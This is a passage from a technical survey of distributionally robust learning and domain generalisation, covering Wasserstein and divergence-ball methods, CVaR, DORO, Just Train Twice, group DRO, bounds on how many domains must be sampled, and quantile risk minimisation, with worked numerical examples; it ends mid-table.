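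*On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) describes a related problem in planning capacity to meet uncertain demand. The Wasserstein distance does not directly limit the relative increase in an event's probability, so the worst-case distribution can greatly exaggerate the probability of a rare disaster. The paper proposes restricting relative changes in probability as well. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) argues more broadly that tractable relaxations of Wasserstein balls admit many invalid distributions, which leads to overly cautious decisions. It proposes building the family from the outputs of a generative model instead.

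Distance can also be a poor guide to which domains are difficult. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, measured distances between image domains in a network's internal representation. One model's accuracy varied between 75% and 90% on domains at the same distance from the training data. The researchers also certified the worst-case loss in this space, where the perturbation problem is much easier because only the final linear layer remains. Unlike Sinha and colleagues, they adjusted the multiplier to match a chosen radius. The certified losses were far above the losses on benchmark domains. Training against the worst case narrowed this gap but slightly reduced accuracy on the training domains. Part of the gap may exist because the certificate covers representations that no real image produces.

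Another remedy is to restrict the directions in which data may move. *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* (Zhu, Wu and Xie, 2026) considers inputs arranged as matrices, such as electricity demand by region and hour. It allows only perturbations of the form $Z = UCV^\top$, where $U$ contains a few regional patterns, $V$ contains a few daily patterns, and $C$ contains the amount of each combination, which can differ between observations. Demand can then rise across a group of regions every evening but cannot change arbitrarily in one region at one hour.

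The restriction can exclude perturbations that matter. Zhu and colleagues bound how much this lowers the worst-case risk and show that the risk is unchanged if the patterns can express all the worst perturbations of the unrestricted problem. The patterns needed for this depend on the loss and the budget, so the ones that explain most of the variation in past data may be the wrong ones to keep.

Even with few directions, the loss may not be concave in the perturbation. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a correction $\kappa(\rho^2 - \|Z\|^2)$, averaged over the observations, with $\kappa$ large enough to make the objective concave. The budget limits the average of $\|Z\|^2$ to $\rho^2$, so the correction is never negative and the corrected maximum is an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The method keeps the chosen radius, whereas Sinha and colleagues let the multiplier determine it. Each step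 of the algorithm also produces a perturbation within the budget, and its risk is a lower bound. The two bounds meet only if the correction shrinks to zero, for example when the worst perturbations use the whole budget. The method evaluates an already trained predictor, and someone must still choose patterns that represent realistic shifts.

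## Protecting every large subgroup when groups are not labelled

A Wasserstein ball contains distributions made by moving examples to new inputs. Another kind of family keeps the examples fixed and changes only their weights. It suits a hospital whose future patients will resemble some unknown part of its past patients. Group DRO covers this case only if every training example has a group label, and such labels may be unavailable. For example, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) point out in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* that US law generally prohibits lenders from asking loan applicants about race.

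### The average loss of the worst share

Let $P$ be the distribution of the training data and fix a share $\alpha$. The family contains every distribution $Q$ for which

$$P = \beta Q + (1-\beta) Q' \quad \text{for some } \beta \ge \alpha \text{ and some distribution } Q'.$$

These are all the subpopulations $Q$ that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. Equivalently, $Q$ multiplies the weight of any example by at most $1/\alpha$, so with $n$ training examples, each weight $q_i$ is at most $1/(\alpha n)$.

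The weighted average loss reaches its inner maximum when the example with the highest loss gets its full allowance, then the next highest, and so on until the weights add up to 1. This maximum is the average loss of the worst $\alpha$ share of the data, which researchers in finance call the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR).

Suppose eight of ten patients have a loss of 0.1, and the other two have losses of 1.0 and 2.0. The mean loss is 0.38. For $\alpha = 20\%$, each patient's weight can be at most 0.5, so the worst case puts half the weight on each of the last two patients, and the CVaR is 1.5.

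The risk of any group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population cannot exceed the CVaR, even if nobody thought to record that group. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) gives a simple case where minimising the CVaR recovers the answer that labels would have given. The data come from several populations with different means and the same Gaussian noise, and the task is to choose one point with small squared distance to the observations. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, the point that minimises the CVaR approaches the point that minimises the largest distance to any population mean.

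### Divergence balls and their dual

CVaR puts a hard cap on the weights. A softer restriction charges for reweighting and limits the total charge. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, the *f-divergence* of $Q$ from $P$ is

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],$$

where $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which $Q$ multiplies an example's weight. The family is the ball of all $Q$ with $D_f(Q\,\|\,P) \le \rho$. The choice $f(t) = \frac12(t-1)^2$ gives the $\chi^2$ divergence. It belongs to a series of divergences, the Cressie–Read family, in which $f$ grows like $t^k$. A smaller $k$ makes large weights cheaper and the ball bigger.

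For $k > 1$, Duchi and Namkoong reduce the maximum over this ball to a search for one number $\eta$:

$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \big(1 + k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell - \eta)_+^{k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*}\right\}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}.$$

Here $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds $\eta$, or zero if it does not. Only losses above the threshold count, so protection against reweighting amounts to control of the upper tail of the losses. CVaR has the same form, with $1/\alpha$ in place of the first factor and $k_* = 1$:

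$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \inf_\eta\left\{\eta + \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+]\right\}.$$

For the ten patients, $\eta = 1.0$ gives $1.0 + 5 \times 0.1 \times 1.0 = 1.5$, as before.

Unlike the Wasserstein dual, this dual uses only the losses and requires no search for perturbed inputs. Computing the maximum is therefore no harder for a fixed deep network than for a linear model. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the whole training problem is convex too.

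Large balls make the worst-case risk harder to estimate, because the tail contains few examples. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the error in the worst-case risk shrinks as $n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in general. Halving the error takes about four times as many examples for $k = 2$ but eight times as many for $k = 1.5$. Zhou and Liu's *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* derives bounds for cases that the original proof technique does not cover. There is no general rule for choosing $k$ and $\rho$, but one heuristic from Duchi and Namkoong is to sort the data by outcome into five equal groups and pick the settings with the lowest loss on the worst group's held-out examples.

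### Mean plus a variance penalty

For the $\chi^2$ ball, the maximum often has an even simpler form. Write the weights on the training examples as $(1 + u_i)/n$, where the $u_i$ average zero. The expected loss is then the mean loss $\bar\ell$ plus the average of $u_i(\ell_i - \bar\ell)$. The ball limits the average of $u_i^2$ to $2\rho$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \bar\ell + \sqrt{2\rho}\; s,$$

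where $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. Equality requires $u_i = \sqrt{2\rho}\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell)/s$. These weights are admissible only if none is negative, so the formula is exact when

$$\sqrt{2\rho}\;\frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{s} \ge -1 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

For the ten patients, $s$ is about 0.603. The smallest $\chi^2$ ball that contains every subpopulation of at least 20% has radius $\frac12(1/\alpha - 1) = 2$. The condition holds at that radius, and the maximum is $0.38 + 2 \times 0.603 \approx 1.59$, slightly above the CVaR of 1.5. At a radius of 8, the condition fails, and the maximum is 2.0, with all the weight on one patient. The formula would give 2.79, which is higher than any patient's loss.

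Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, prove that if the losses span a range $M$, the formula is too high by at most $2M\rho$. Their radius shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so this error soon becomes negligible. A ball this small guards against sampling error, but guarding against a real change in the population requires a radius that stays fixed as the data grow, and the formula may then be very inaccurate.

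Directly minimising the mean plus a standard-deviation penalty is generally a non-convex problem, even when the losses are convex. The maximum over the ball stays convex and, as *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) notes, penalises only downside risk. The variance here is between the losses on individual examples, whereas Krueger and colleagues penalise the variance of risks across domains.

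### When the maximum leads back to ERM

An inner maximum that is easy to compute can still be the wrong one to minimise. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) show in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for classification error, DRO over an f-divergence ball ranks classifiers just as ERM does.

With the 0–1 loss, the worst reweighting shifts weight from correct answers to errors, and it doesn't matter which errors. The worst-case risk therefore depends only on the overall error rate. For CVaR, it equals the error rate divided by $\alpha$, capped at 100%.

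Suppose classifier A is wrong on half of a group that makes up 20% of the patients and makes no other errors. Classifier B is wrong on 12% of the patients in every group.

| Classifier | Average error | CVaR at $\alpha = 20\%$ | Error in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 12% | 60% | 12% |

Both ERM and CVaR select A. The bound on group risk holds for both classifiers, but for B it is five times too high, because the worst 20% of the data consists of unrelated errors rather than a group. CVaR is 100% for every classifier whose average error is at least $\alpha$, so it cannot distinguish between them.

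Training usually uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead of the 0–1 loss. Hu and colleagues prove that the result still holds for many standard losses and differentiable $f$ if the learner knows the training distribution and can choose any classifier. Some solution of the DRO problem then makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest average error. For restricted models with a single real-valued output, including neural networks, they also prove that every stationary point of the DRO objective is a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily.

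The last theorem does not rule out a benefit from DRO, since a steeper loss can change which errors a limited model makes. The objection mostly does not apply to regression, which usually uses the same loss for training and testing.

### Outliers and unstable training

A steeper loss also makes a model more sensitive to outliers. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and measured accuracy on four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. CVaR and $\chi^2$ training had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and both accuracies jumped up and down between passes through the data. The DRO losses fell steadily, so the problem was the objective, not the optimiser.

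The researchers then trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this five times, which removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. Both DRO methods became accurate and stable. This alone does not prove that outliers caused the earlier problems, because the deleted examples may have included difficult but correctly labelled people. In a more direct test, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. ERM performed only slightly worse, while the two DRO methods again became inaccurate and unstable.

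Their remedy, DORO, assumes that a share $\epsilon$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of examples and sort them by loss.
2. Set aside the share $\epsilon$ with the highest losses.
3. Find the best threshold $\eta$ for the remaining examples.
4. Update the model to reduce the resulting worst-case loss.

With $\epsilon = 10\%$, the patient with loss 2.0 drops out of the earlier example. The worst 20% of the other nine is 1.8 patients, so the CVaR becomes $(1.0 + 0.8 \times 0.1)/1.8 = 0.6$ instead of 1.5. Dropping this patient is an improvement if the doctor recorded the wrong diagnosis, but if the patient is the only one with a rare condition, the method has discarded the case it was supposed to protect.

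The table shows results on CelebA and on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. Each dataset has 16 overlapping groups. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across passes through the CelebA data.

| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, worst group | CelebA, variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
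| ERM | 95.0 | 53.9 | 64.6 | 8.6 |
| CVaR | 82.8 | 66.4 | 63.9 | 21.5 |
| CVaR with DORO | 92.9 | 72.2 | 68.0 | 16.8 |
| $\chi^2$ | 83.9 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 19.1 |
| $\chi^2$ with DORO | 82.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 | 13.0 |

On CelebA, plain CVaR beats ERM by 12 points on the worst group, so CVaR does not always collapse to ERM. DORO adds another six points to CVaR's worst-group accuracy and recovers most of the lost average accuracy, but it remains less stable than ERM. For the $\chi^2$ ball on CelebA, DORO's gain is smaller than the uncertainty in the results.

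The formal guarantee explains little of this. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, but DORO worked best at $\alpha = 25\%$ among the values tested. At that value, the family excludes the group, whose risk could be about 31 times the CVaR. Zhai and colleagues also prove that, with contaminated data, the worst-group risk is at most three times the DORO objective or $3\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}/\alpha$, whichever is larger, where $\sigma$ bounds the root-mean-square loss. For $\alpha = \epsilon = 1\%$, the second quantity is about $30\sigma$, which is too large to be useful.

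### Tying the weights together

The collapse to ERM and the sensitivity to outliers both occur because the family lets each example's weight change independently. Hu and colleagues therefore propose giving all examples in the same category the same weight. A user might define the categories by diagnosis, or by when and where the data were collected. The worst case then depends on a few weights, one per category.

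For the $\chi^2$-type divergence $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ and a moderate radius $\delta$, the maximum is the average risk plus $\sqrt\delta$ times the standard deviation of the category risks. With $\delta = 0.5$ and the patient groups as categories, classifier A has a worst-case error of $10\% + 0.71 \times 20\% \approx 24\%$. Classifier B has a worst-case error of 12%, because its error is the same in every group, so the method correctly selects B.

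Hu and colleagues tested linear models on four datasets whose classes contained several known subcategories. On all four, DRO with independent weights had a higher worst-case error over changes in the subcategories than ERM, while DRO with shared weights had the lowest. On a letter-recognition task, the worst-case errors were 60.1% with independent weights, 52.1% for ERM and 43.0% with shared weights. However, the average error on that task rose from 17.5% under ERM to 34.2% with shared weights. Sharing weights also again requires someone to choose and record the categories.

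Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong avoid this by letting the weights depend on the input but not on the label. This is covariate shift restricted to subpopulations of at least a share $\alpha$. The maximum is the CVaR of the *conditional* risk, the expected loss given the input:

$$\inf_\eta\left\{\eta + \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X] - \eta\big)_+\Big]\right\}.$$

Suppose half of the patients with a certain record have a disease. Any yes-or-no prediction based on that record is then wrong for half of these patients. If weights can depend on the label, the worst-case weighting includes only the patients for whom the prediction is wrong, so the error is 100%, compared with 50% if weights depend only on the record.

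One of their examples shows how noise can hide a minority. In 85% of cases, the input $x$ is between 0 and 1 and the outcome is $x$ plus noise with standard deviation 1. In the other 15%, $x$ is between $-1$ and 0 and the outcome is exactly $-x$. The model is a single line through the origin, fitted to both groups, and the loss is the absolute error. ERM gives a slope of 1, with an average loss of 1.0 in the minority and 0.80 in the majority. A slope of 0.5 would lower the minority's loss to about 0.75 and raise the majority's to about 0.83. But if weights can depend on the outcome, the worst case consists mainly of majority examples with large noise, so the minority has little influence. Weights that depend only on $x$ cannot single out those examples.

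The main difficulty is estimating the expected loss at each input, rather than optimisation, because most inputs occur only once, with a single label. One solution is to collect several labels for each input, as in a dataset where 13 people rated the similarity of each word pair. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes gradually with the input and allow only weights that also change gradually. In the dual, this lets the method average a high loss with the losses of nearby examples, with a penalty that grows with their distance, so an isolated high loss counts for less than a cluster of them. The method reduces to ERM with maximum smoothing and to DRO with independent weights when there is no smoothing.

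The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input variables $d$ grows. In the most favourable case, the error shrinks as $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, so with ten variables, halving it could take about 2,000 times as many examples. In simulations with 50 variables and more than 1,000 examples, however, the method had a lower loss on the worst 5% of inputs than both ERM and ordinary DRO.

Duchi and colleagues also extend the method to records that omit a relevant variable, such as income, provided the analyst can bound how much that variable changes the expected loss. As the bound grows, the objective again approaches ordinary DRO.

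### Inferring groups from a first model's errors

A different approach gives up the guarantee and uses the errors of one model to guess which examples belong to neglected groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, propose a simple version, JTT:

1. Train a model by ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new model on data in which each of these examples appears $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

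Training in the first step must stop after a few passes, when the model has learned the spurious feature but has not memorised the exceptions. If training continues for too long, the model classifies every training example correctly and the list of errors is empty. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also points out this weakness.

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with CVaR and Learning from Failure (LfF), a 2020 method that trains both models at the same time and deliberately biases the first towards easy examples. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent. Only group DRO used group labels for training.

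| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average. Its CivilComments result is less impressive than it looks, because balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO on that dataset.

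The composition of the error list explains much of the pattern. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set but 19.1% of the error list, which contains 87.5% of all the training images in that group. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share rises only from 1.0% of the training set to 2.2% of the error list, and JTT closes only about half of the gap. Which individual examples are on the list hardly matters, since replacing each image on the Waterbirds list with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore appears to work as an approximate form of group balancing.

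CVaR also gives more weight to examples with high losses, but it selects them again at every step. On Waterbirds, the share of selected examples showing waterbirds on land fluctuated between 1% and 10%. Liu and colleagues reproduced the problem in JTT by updating the error list during the second round of training. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the list every 50 passes but 77.1% when they updated it every 10. Keeping the list fixed seems to prevent training from repeatedly shifting weight to the examples it has just underweighted.

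### Labelled groups for validation

All of these methods still use some group labels. Liu and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose the length of the first round, the factor $\lambda$ and the other settings. When they instead chose the settings with the best average accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both of these lower figures are below those of ERM tuned with group labels. CVaR and LfF also lost between 14 and 53 points.

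The labelled set can be small, but someone still has to know which groups to label. On Waterbirds, 119 validation images gave 86.9%, as good as the full set, although half that number gave only 76.0%.

Zhai and colleagues tried to select models without group labels, for example by choosing the one with the lowest CVaR on validation data. None of their rules worked satisfactorily. This is a serious problem for using CVaR as a surrogate for worst-group accuracy, because if CVaR tracked that accuracy, a model with a low CVaR should perform well on its worst group.

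Later methods need less tuning but still require group labels. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trains a network on one part of the data and retrains its final layer on another. The only extra setting is the size of the split. The method compares well with JTT and group DRO, but needs group labels at least for validation. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still distinguishes methods that train on group labels from those that use them only for tuning and early stopping.

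Other measures computed from a trained model are not a safe substitute for group accuracies either. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) audits fixed models by measuring how much statistical information they carry about each group. On Waterbirds, this measure was lowest for landbirds on land, where accuracy was 97.3%, while accuracy was lowest for waterbirds on land, at 56.5%.

If labelled groups are available after training, they can be used to adjust a model's predictions as well as to guide tuning. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) considers models that output a set of possible labels, and measures coverage, which is how often the set contains the true label. Adjusting the thresholds for including a label protected the worst group better than robust training did. When each group had its own threshold, the group that most often had the lowest coverage did so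 in only 30–41% of evaluations, compared with the 25% expected if all four groups were equally likely to be last.

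## How many domains must be sampled to cover unseen ones

Wasserstein balls and subpopulation families both start from one training distribution. When data come from many domains, the domains themselves can be treated as a sample. For example, a health ministry might collect records from 100 randomly chosen hospitals and want a predictor that works at all the others. The family is every hospital in the country. A probability distribution over domains, called a *meta-distribution*, gives how likely each hospital is to be sampled.

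### What a sample of domains misses

The largest risk among the sampled domains cannot exceed the largest risk in the family, and it is often much lower. If a predictor fails on a share $\gamma$ of domains, $n$ independent draws miss all of them with probability $(1-\gamma)^n$. For $\gamma = 1\%$, this probability is about 37% at $n = 100$ and first falls below 5% at $n = 299$.

Training makes the problem worse, because the learner chooses a predictor after seeing the sample. If each of 1,000 candidates fails at 1% of hospitals, about 366 of them will show no failures in a sample of 100 hospitals. In general, if each of $N$ candidates fails at a fraction $\gamma$ of hospitals, the probability that at least one passes at all $n$ sampled hospitals is at most $N(1-\gamma)^n$. In the example, sampling about 990 hospitals brings this bound below 5%.

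The number of hospitals needed grows only with the logarithm of $N$, but a model with real-valued parameters has infinitely many candidates. In that case, the number needed depends on how many different patterns of success and failure the candidates can produce across a set of domains.

### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork and colleagues measure this with the *domain shattering dimension*. Fix an acceptable error $\tau$ and a margin $\mu$. A class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers shatters a set $S$ of domains if, for every subset $E$ of $S$, it contains a classifier $f_E$ with

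$$R_D(f_E) < \tau - \mu \ \text{ for } D \in E, \qquad R_D(f_E) > \tau \ \text{ for } D \in S \setminus E.$$

The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set of domains in the family that $\mathcal{H}$ shatters. With $\tau = 30\%$ and $\mu = 10\%$, $\mathcal{H}$ shatters three hospitals if, for each of their eight subsets, some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ has an error below 20% at the hospitals in the subset and above 30% at the rest. A classifier with an error below 20% at two of these hospitals can therefore have an error either below 20% or above 30% at the third.

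The dimension depends on the classifiers and the domains together. Suppose the hospitals fall into 12 types, and no classifier's error varies by more than $\mu$ between hospitals of the same type. A shattered set can then contain only one hospital of each type, so $d$ is at most 12, however complex the classifiers are.

### The min-max rule and its guarantee

The learner estimates every classifier's error on each of the $n$ sampled domains to within $\varepsilon$. It then picks the classifier with the smallest estimated maximum:

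$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}}\ \max_{i \le n}\ \hat R_{D_i}(f).$$

Assume that some classifier in the class has an error of at most $\tau - \mu - 2\varepsilon$ on all domains, except perhaps a set with probability zero. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sampled domains,

$$\Pr_{D}\big[R_D(\hat f) > \tau\big] \le C\,\frac{d\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

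where $C$ is a constant.

The proof first bounds the error of $\hat f$ on the sampled domains. The good classifier's largest estimated error on these domains is below $\tau - \mu - \varepsilon$, and that of $\hat f$ is no higher. The estimates are off by less than $\varepsilon$, so the true error of $\hat f$ is below $\tau - \mu$ on every sampled domain.

To extend this to unseen domains, we imagine a second sample of $n$ domains. A classifier that fails on more than a share $\gamma$ of the family would probably fail on more than $\gamma n/2$ domains in the second sample. If we pool the samples and split them at random, all these failures fall in the second half with probability at most $(1-\gamma/4)^n$. We need to consider only about $(2n)^{O(d \log 2n)}$ patterns of success and failure on the $2n$ domains. Multiplying this number by the probability gives the bound, and the logarithm of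 the number of patterns is the source of the $\log^2 n$. The margin keeps the number of patterns small, because an error between $\tau-\mu$ and $\tau$ counts as neither a success nor a failure.

The squared logarithm slows the bound's decline as domains are added. With $d = 10$ and $C = 1$, and ignoring the $\delta$ term, the bound is 48% for 1,000 domains and 8.5% for 10,000. The true constant may differ, so these figures only illustrate the scaling. Dwork and colleagues also note that $d$ is generally difficult to compute. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding what determines the number of domains needed than for deciding when a ministry can stop collecting data.

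The rule uses neither $\tau$ nor $\mu$, so the same trained classifier has a guarantee at every threshold. If a higher error is acceptable, $\tau$ and $\mu$ can increase together, which can only lower $d$ and therefore the bound.

### A nearly matching lower bound

Dwork and colleagues also prove that, in general, no learner can guarantee a failure share below the order of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/n$. This matches the upper bound up to a factor of $\log^2 n$, although the proof adds a few domains to the family and applies to an error threshold lower than $\tau$.

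The added domains are altered copies of $d$ shattered domains. A share $\lambda = (\tau-\mu)/(1-\tau)$ of each copy consists of the original inputs with their labels reversed, and every classifier in the class gets the rest right. For $\tau = 30\%$ and $\mu = 10\%$, $\lambda$ is 2/7, so a classifier with error $e$ on the original has an error of at least $\frac27(1-e)$ on the copy. For any $e$, one of the two errors is at least 2/9, or about 22%. A coin toss decides whether the original or the copy exists, and a learner that has not sampled the existing one can only guess which it is. Yet for every outcome of the tosses, some classifier in the class has an error below 20% on all the existing domains.

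The lower bound can fail without added domains. If the domains in a known family share no inputs, the learner can choose the best labels for all of them in advance, however large $d$ is.

The dimension is also at most of order $d_{\mathrm{VC}} \log(1/\mu)$, where $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ is the VC dimension of the class, so every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable across domains. Some classes reach this order. For example, classifiers that compare a single number with a cutoff have a VC dimension of 1, but with a margin of one percentage point they can shatter at least four domains. When the domains are similar, the number of domains needed can be far smaller than the VC dimension suggests.

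### What the guarantee requires

The theorem covers almost all domains, but not the worst one. A hospital with probability 0.01% under the meta-distribution may have an error of 100% without violating any realistic bound. The theorem also assumes that domains are drawn independently and that one predictor performs well on nearly the whole family. Using it requires solving the min-max problem, which is computationally hard in general even when the domains are known.

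Estimating all the errors also takes on the order of $(d_{\mathrm{VC}} + \log(n/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ labelled examples from every sampled domain. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues reduce the total number of examples by accepting classifiers that meet the error threshold on, say, 99% of the sampled domains instead of all of them. Suppose some classifier has 10% error on every sampled domain, and 20% is acceptable. For 1,000 domains and a VC dimension of 10, the total falls from the order of 200,000 examples to 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

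In the strict version, the learner must examine each domain closely because a bad classifier may fail on only one of them. In the relaxed version, a classifier counts as bad only if it fails on more than 1% of the domains, so the learner can draw a small batch of examples from each of a set of randomly chosen domains and keep the classifier that fails on the fewest batches. The number of sampled domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, and the tolerated 1% adds to the share of unseen domains where the classifier may fail.

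The same paper also considers domains that an adversary chooses. No method can then guarantee a low error on a new domain, so the learner can only be guaranteed to do about as well there as the worst classifier that is acceptable on the observed domains. This guarantee is useful only if all such classifiers do well on the new domain. In the worst case, labelled examples from the new hospital reduce the amount of other data needed only when there are nearly enough of them to learn from that hospital alone.

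### How many domains a low average error requires

In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a lower bound for a different quantity, the average error across domains. They compare a learner's average error with that of the best possible classifier for the mixture of all domains. In their hard cases, coin tosses determine each domain's data distribution, and the best classifier depends on the bias of the coins. Even with unlimited data from one domain, a learner can determine the results of that domain's tosses but not the bias.

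Let $m$ be the number of possible inputs and let $h$ be the smallest permitted bias, where 0 means a fair coin. For any learner, some meta-distribution gives an expected excess error of at least

$$c\,\min\left\{\frac{m-1}{n h},\ \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{n}}\right\},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If the coins may be nearly fair, an excess error of $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $(m-1)/\varepsilon^2$ domains, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many.

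| | Dwork and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Share of domains with error above $\tau$ | Average error minus the lowest possible average error |
| Sampling | Independent draws of domains | Independent draws of domains |
| Assumption about classifiers | One in the class does well on practically every domain | The class contains the best classifier for the mixture and has a VC dimension of at least $m$ |
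| Data per domain | Enough to estimate every error to within $\varepsilon$ | Unlimited |
| Domains | About $d/\gamma$ suffice for a failure share $\gamma$, up to logarithms | About $(m-1)/\varepsilon^2$ are necessary in the hardest cases, if $n$ is at least the VC dimension |

The results are compatible because Dwork and colleagues assume that some single classifier does well on all the domains. When the coins are nearly fair, the domains often disagree about the labels and no such classifier exists.

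Wang and colleagues also trained models on coloured digits, where the rate at which colour agrees with the label varies between domains. ERM's test accuracy rose from 67.0% with four training domains to 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192, close to the 75% achievable from digit shape alone. Group DRO's results were almost identical. However, colour was uninformative in the test domain, so that domain lay in the middle of the training range, not at an extreme. Colour also becomes uninformative in the pooled data as the number of randomly drawn domains grows, which may explain much of ERM's improvement.

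The seven datasets in DomainBed, a standard benchmark suite, have at most six domains each. Even if six domains were a random sample and a predictor chosen in advance succeeded on all of them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 39% of domains.

Two papers from 2026 also study average error. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a rule for the number of examples per domain: a fixed minimum plus a term inversely proportional to the number of domains. The proof wrongly assumes that one classifier fitted to the pooled data has an average training loss no higher than that of classifiers fitted separately to each domain. The reverse is true. If two hospitals give the same record opposite labels, any single classifier is wrong at one of them, however much data they supply. The proof therefore does not support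 the rule for domains that conflict.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, derive a bound that depends on the curvature of the space in which a model represents its inputs. They assume covariate shift and limit how far any domain may depart from a reference distribution $\nu$, the average of all domains. They measure this departure by the largest value of $\int (dD/d\nu)^2\, d\nu$ over all domains $D$ in the family. For a hospital whose patients are spread evenly over 1% of the reference population, this integral is 100. A single unusual hospital can thus determine the measure, even though the bound concerns only the average.

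### Minimising a quantile of the risks

Dwork and colleagues fix an acceptable error and bound the share of domains that exceed it. The compromise that Eastwood and colleagues propose, *quantile risk minimisation*, instead fixes the share $\alpha$ of domains where a limit on the risk must hold, and minimises that limit:

$$\min_f\ \inf\big\{t : \Pr_D[R_D(f) \le t] \ge \alpha\big\}.$$

With only a few training domains, the raw data barely determine a high quantile. Eastwood and colleagues therefore smooth the observed risks by replacing each one with a small bell curve, a technique called *kernel density estimation*. The estimated distribution then has a tail beyond the largest observed risk. A simpler variant fits a single bell curve to all the risks, so that the estimated quantile is

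$$\text{mean} + z_\alpha \times \text{standard deviation},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.28 for $\alpha = 90\%$ and 2.33 for $\alpha = 99\%$. For observed risks of 10%, 20% and 30%, the estimates are about 33% and 43%.

As $\alpha$ approaches 100%, $z_\alpha$ grows without limit and the standard deviation dominates. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the method then approaches the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is equal in all domains, if such a predictor exists. For the kernel version, the width of the bell curves must also depend suitably on the spread of the risks. This limit differs from minimising the largest training risk. In their experiment on coloured digits with two training domains, $\alpha = 50\%$ gave the lowest value of the largest training risk, while higher values of $\alpha$ increased it but made the risks in the two domains more equal.

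Equal risks are a poor goal when some domains are noisier than others. If the best possible model is wrong on 40% of cases at one hospital, equal risks would require an error rate of at least 40% at every hospital.

*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) raises two further objections. The learner has fitted the predictor to the training domains, so its risks there are a questionable substitute for its risks on new ones, and kernel density estimation is difficult with few domains. Eastwood and colleagues concede that $\alpha$ matches the true probability only when there are many domains, but argue that $\alpha$ still controls how cautious the predictor is when there are few. But smoothing cannot reveal a kind of domain that is entirely missing from the sample. If the uneven predictor from the two-predictor example is perfect on every sampled domain, the single-curve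 estimate is zero at every $\alpha$.

The main experiments use data with many domains. In iWildCam, the task is to identify animals in photographs, and each domain is one automatic camera. There are 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. The table gives the test risks, measured by the loss.

| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
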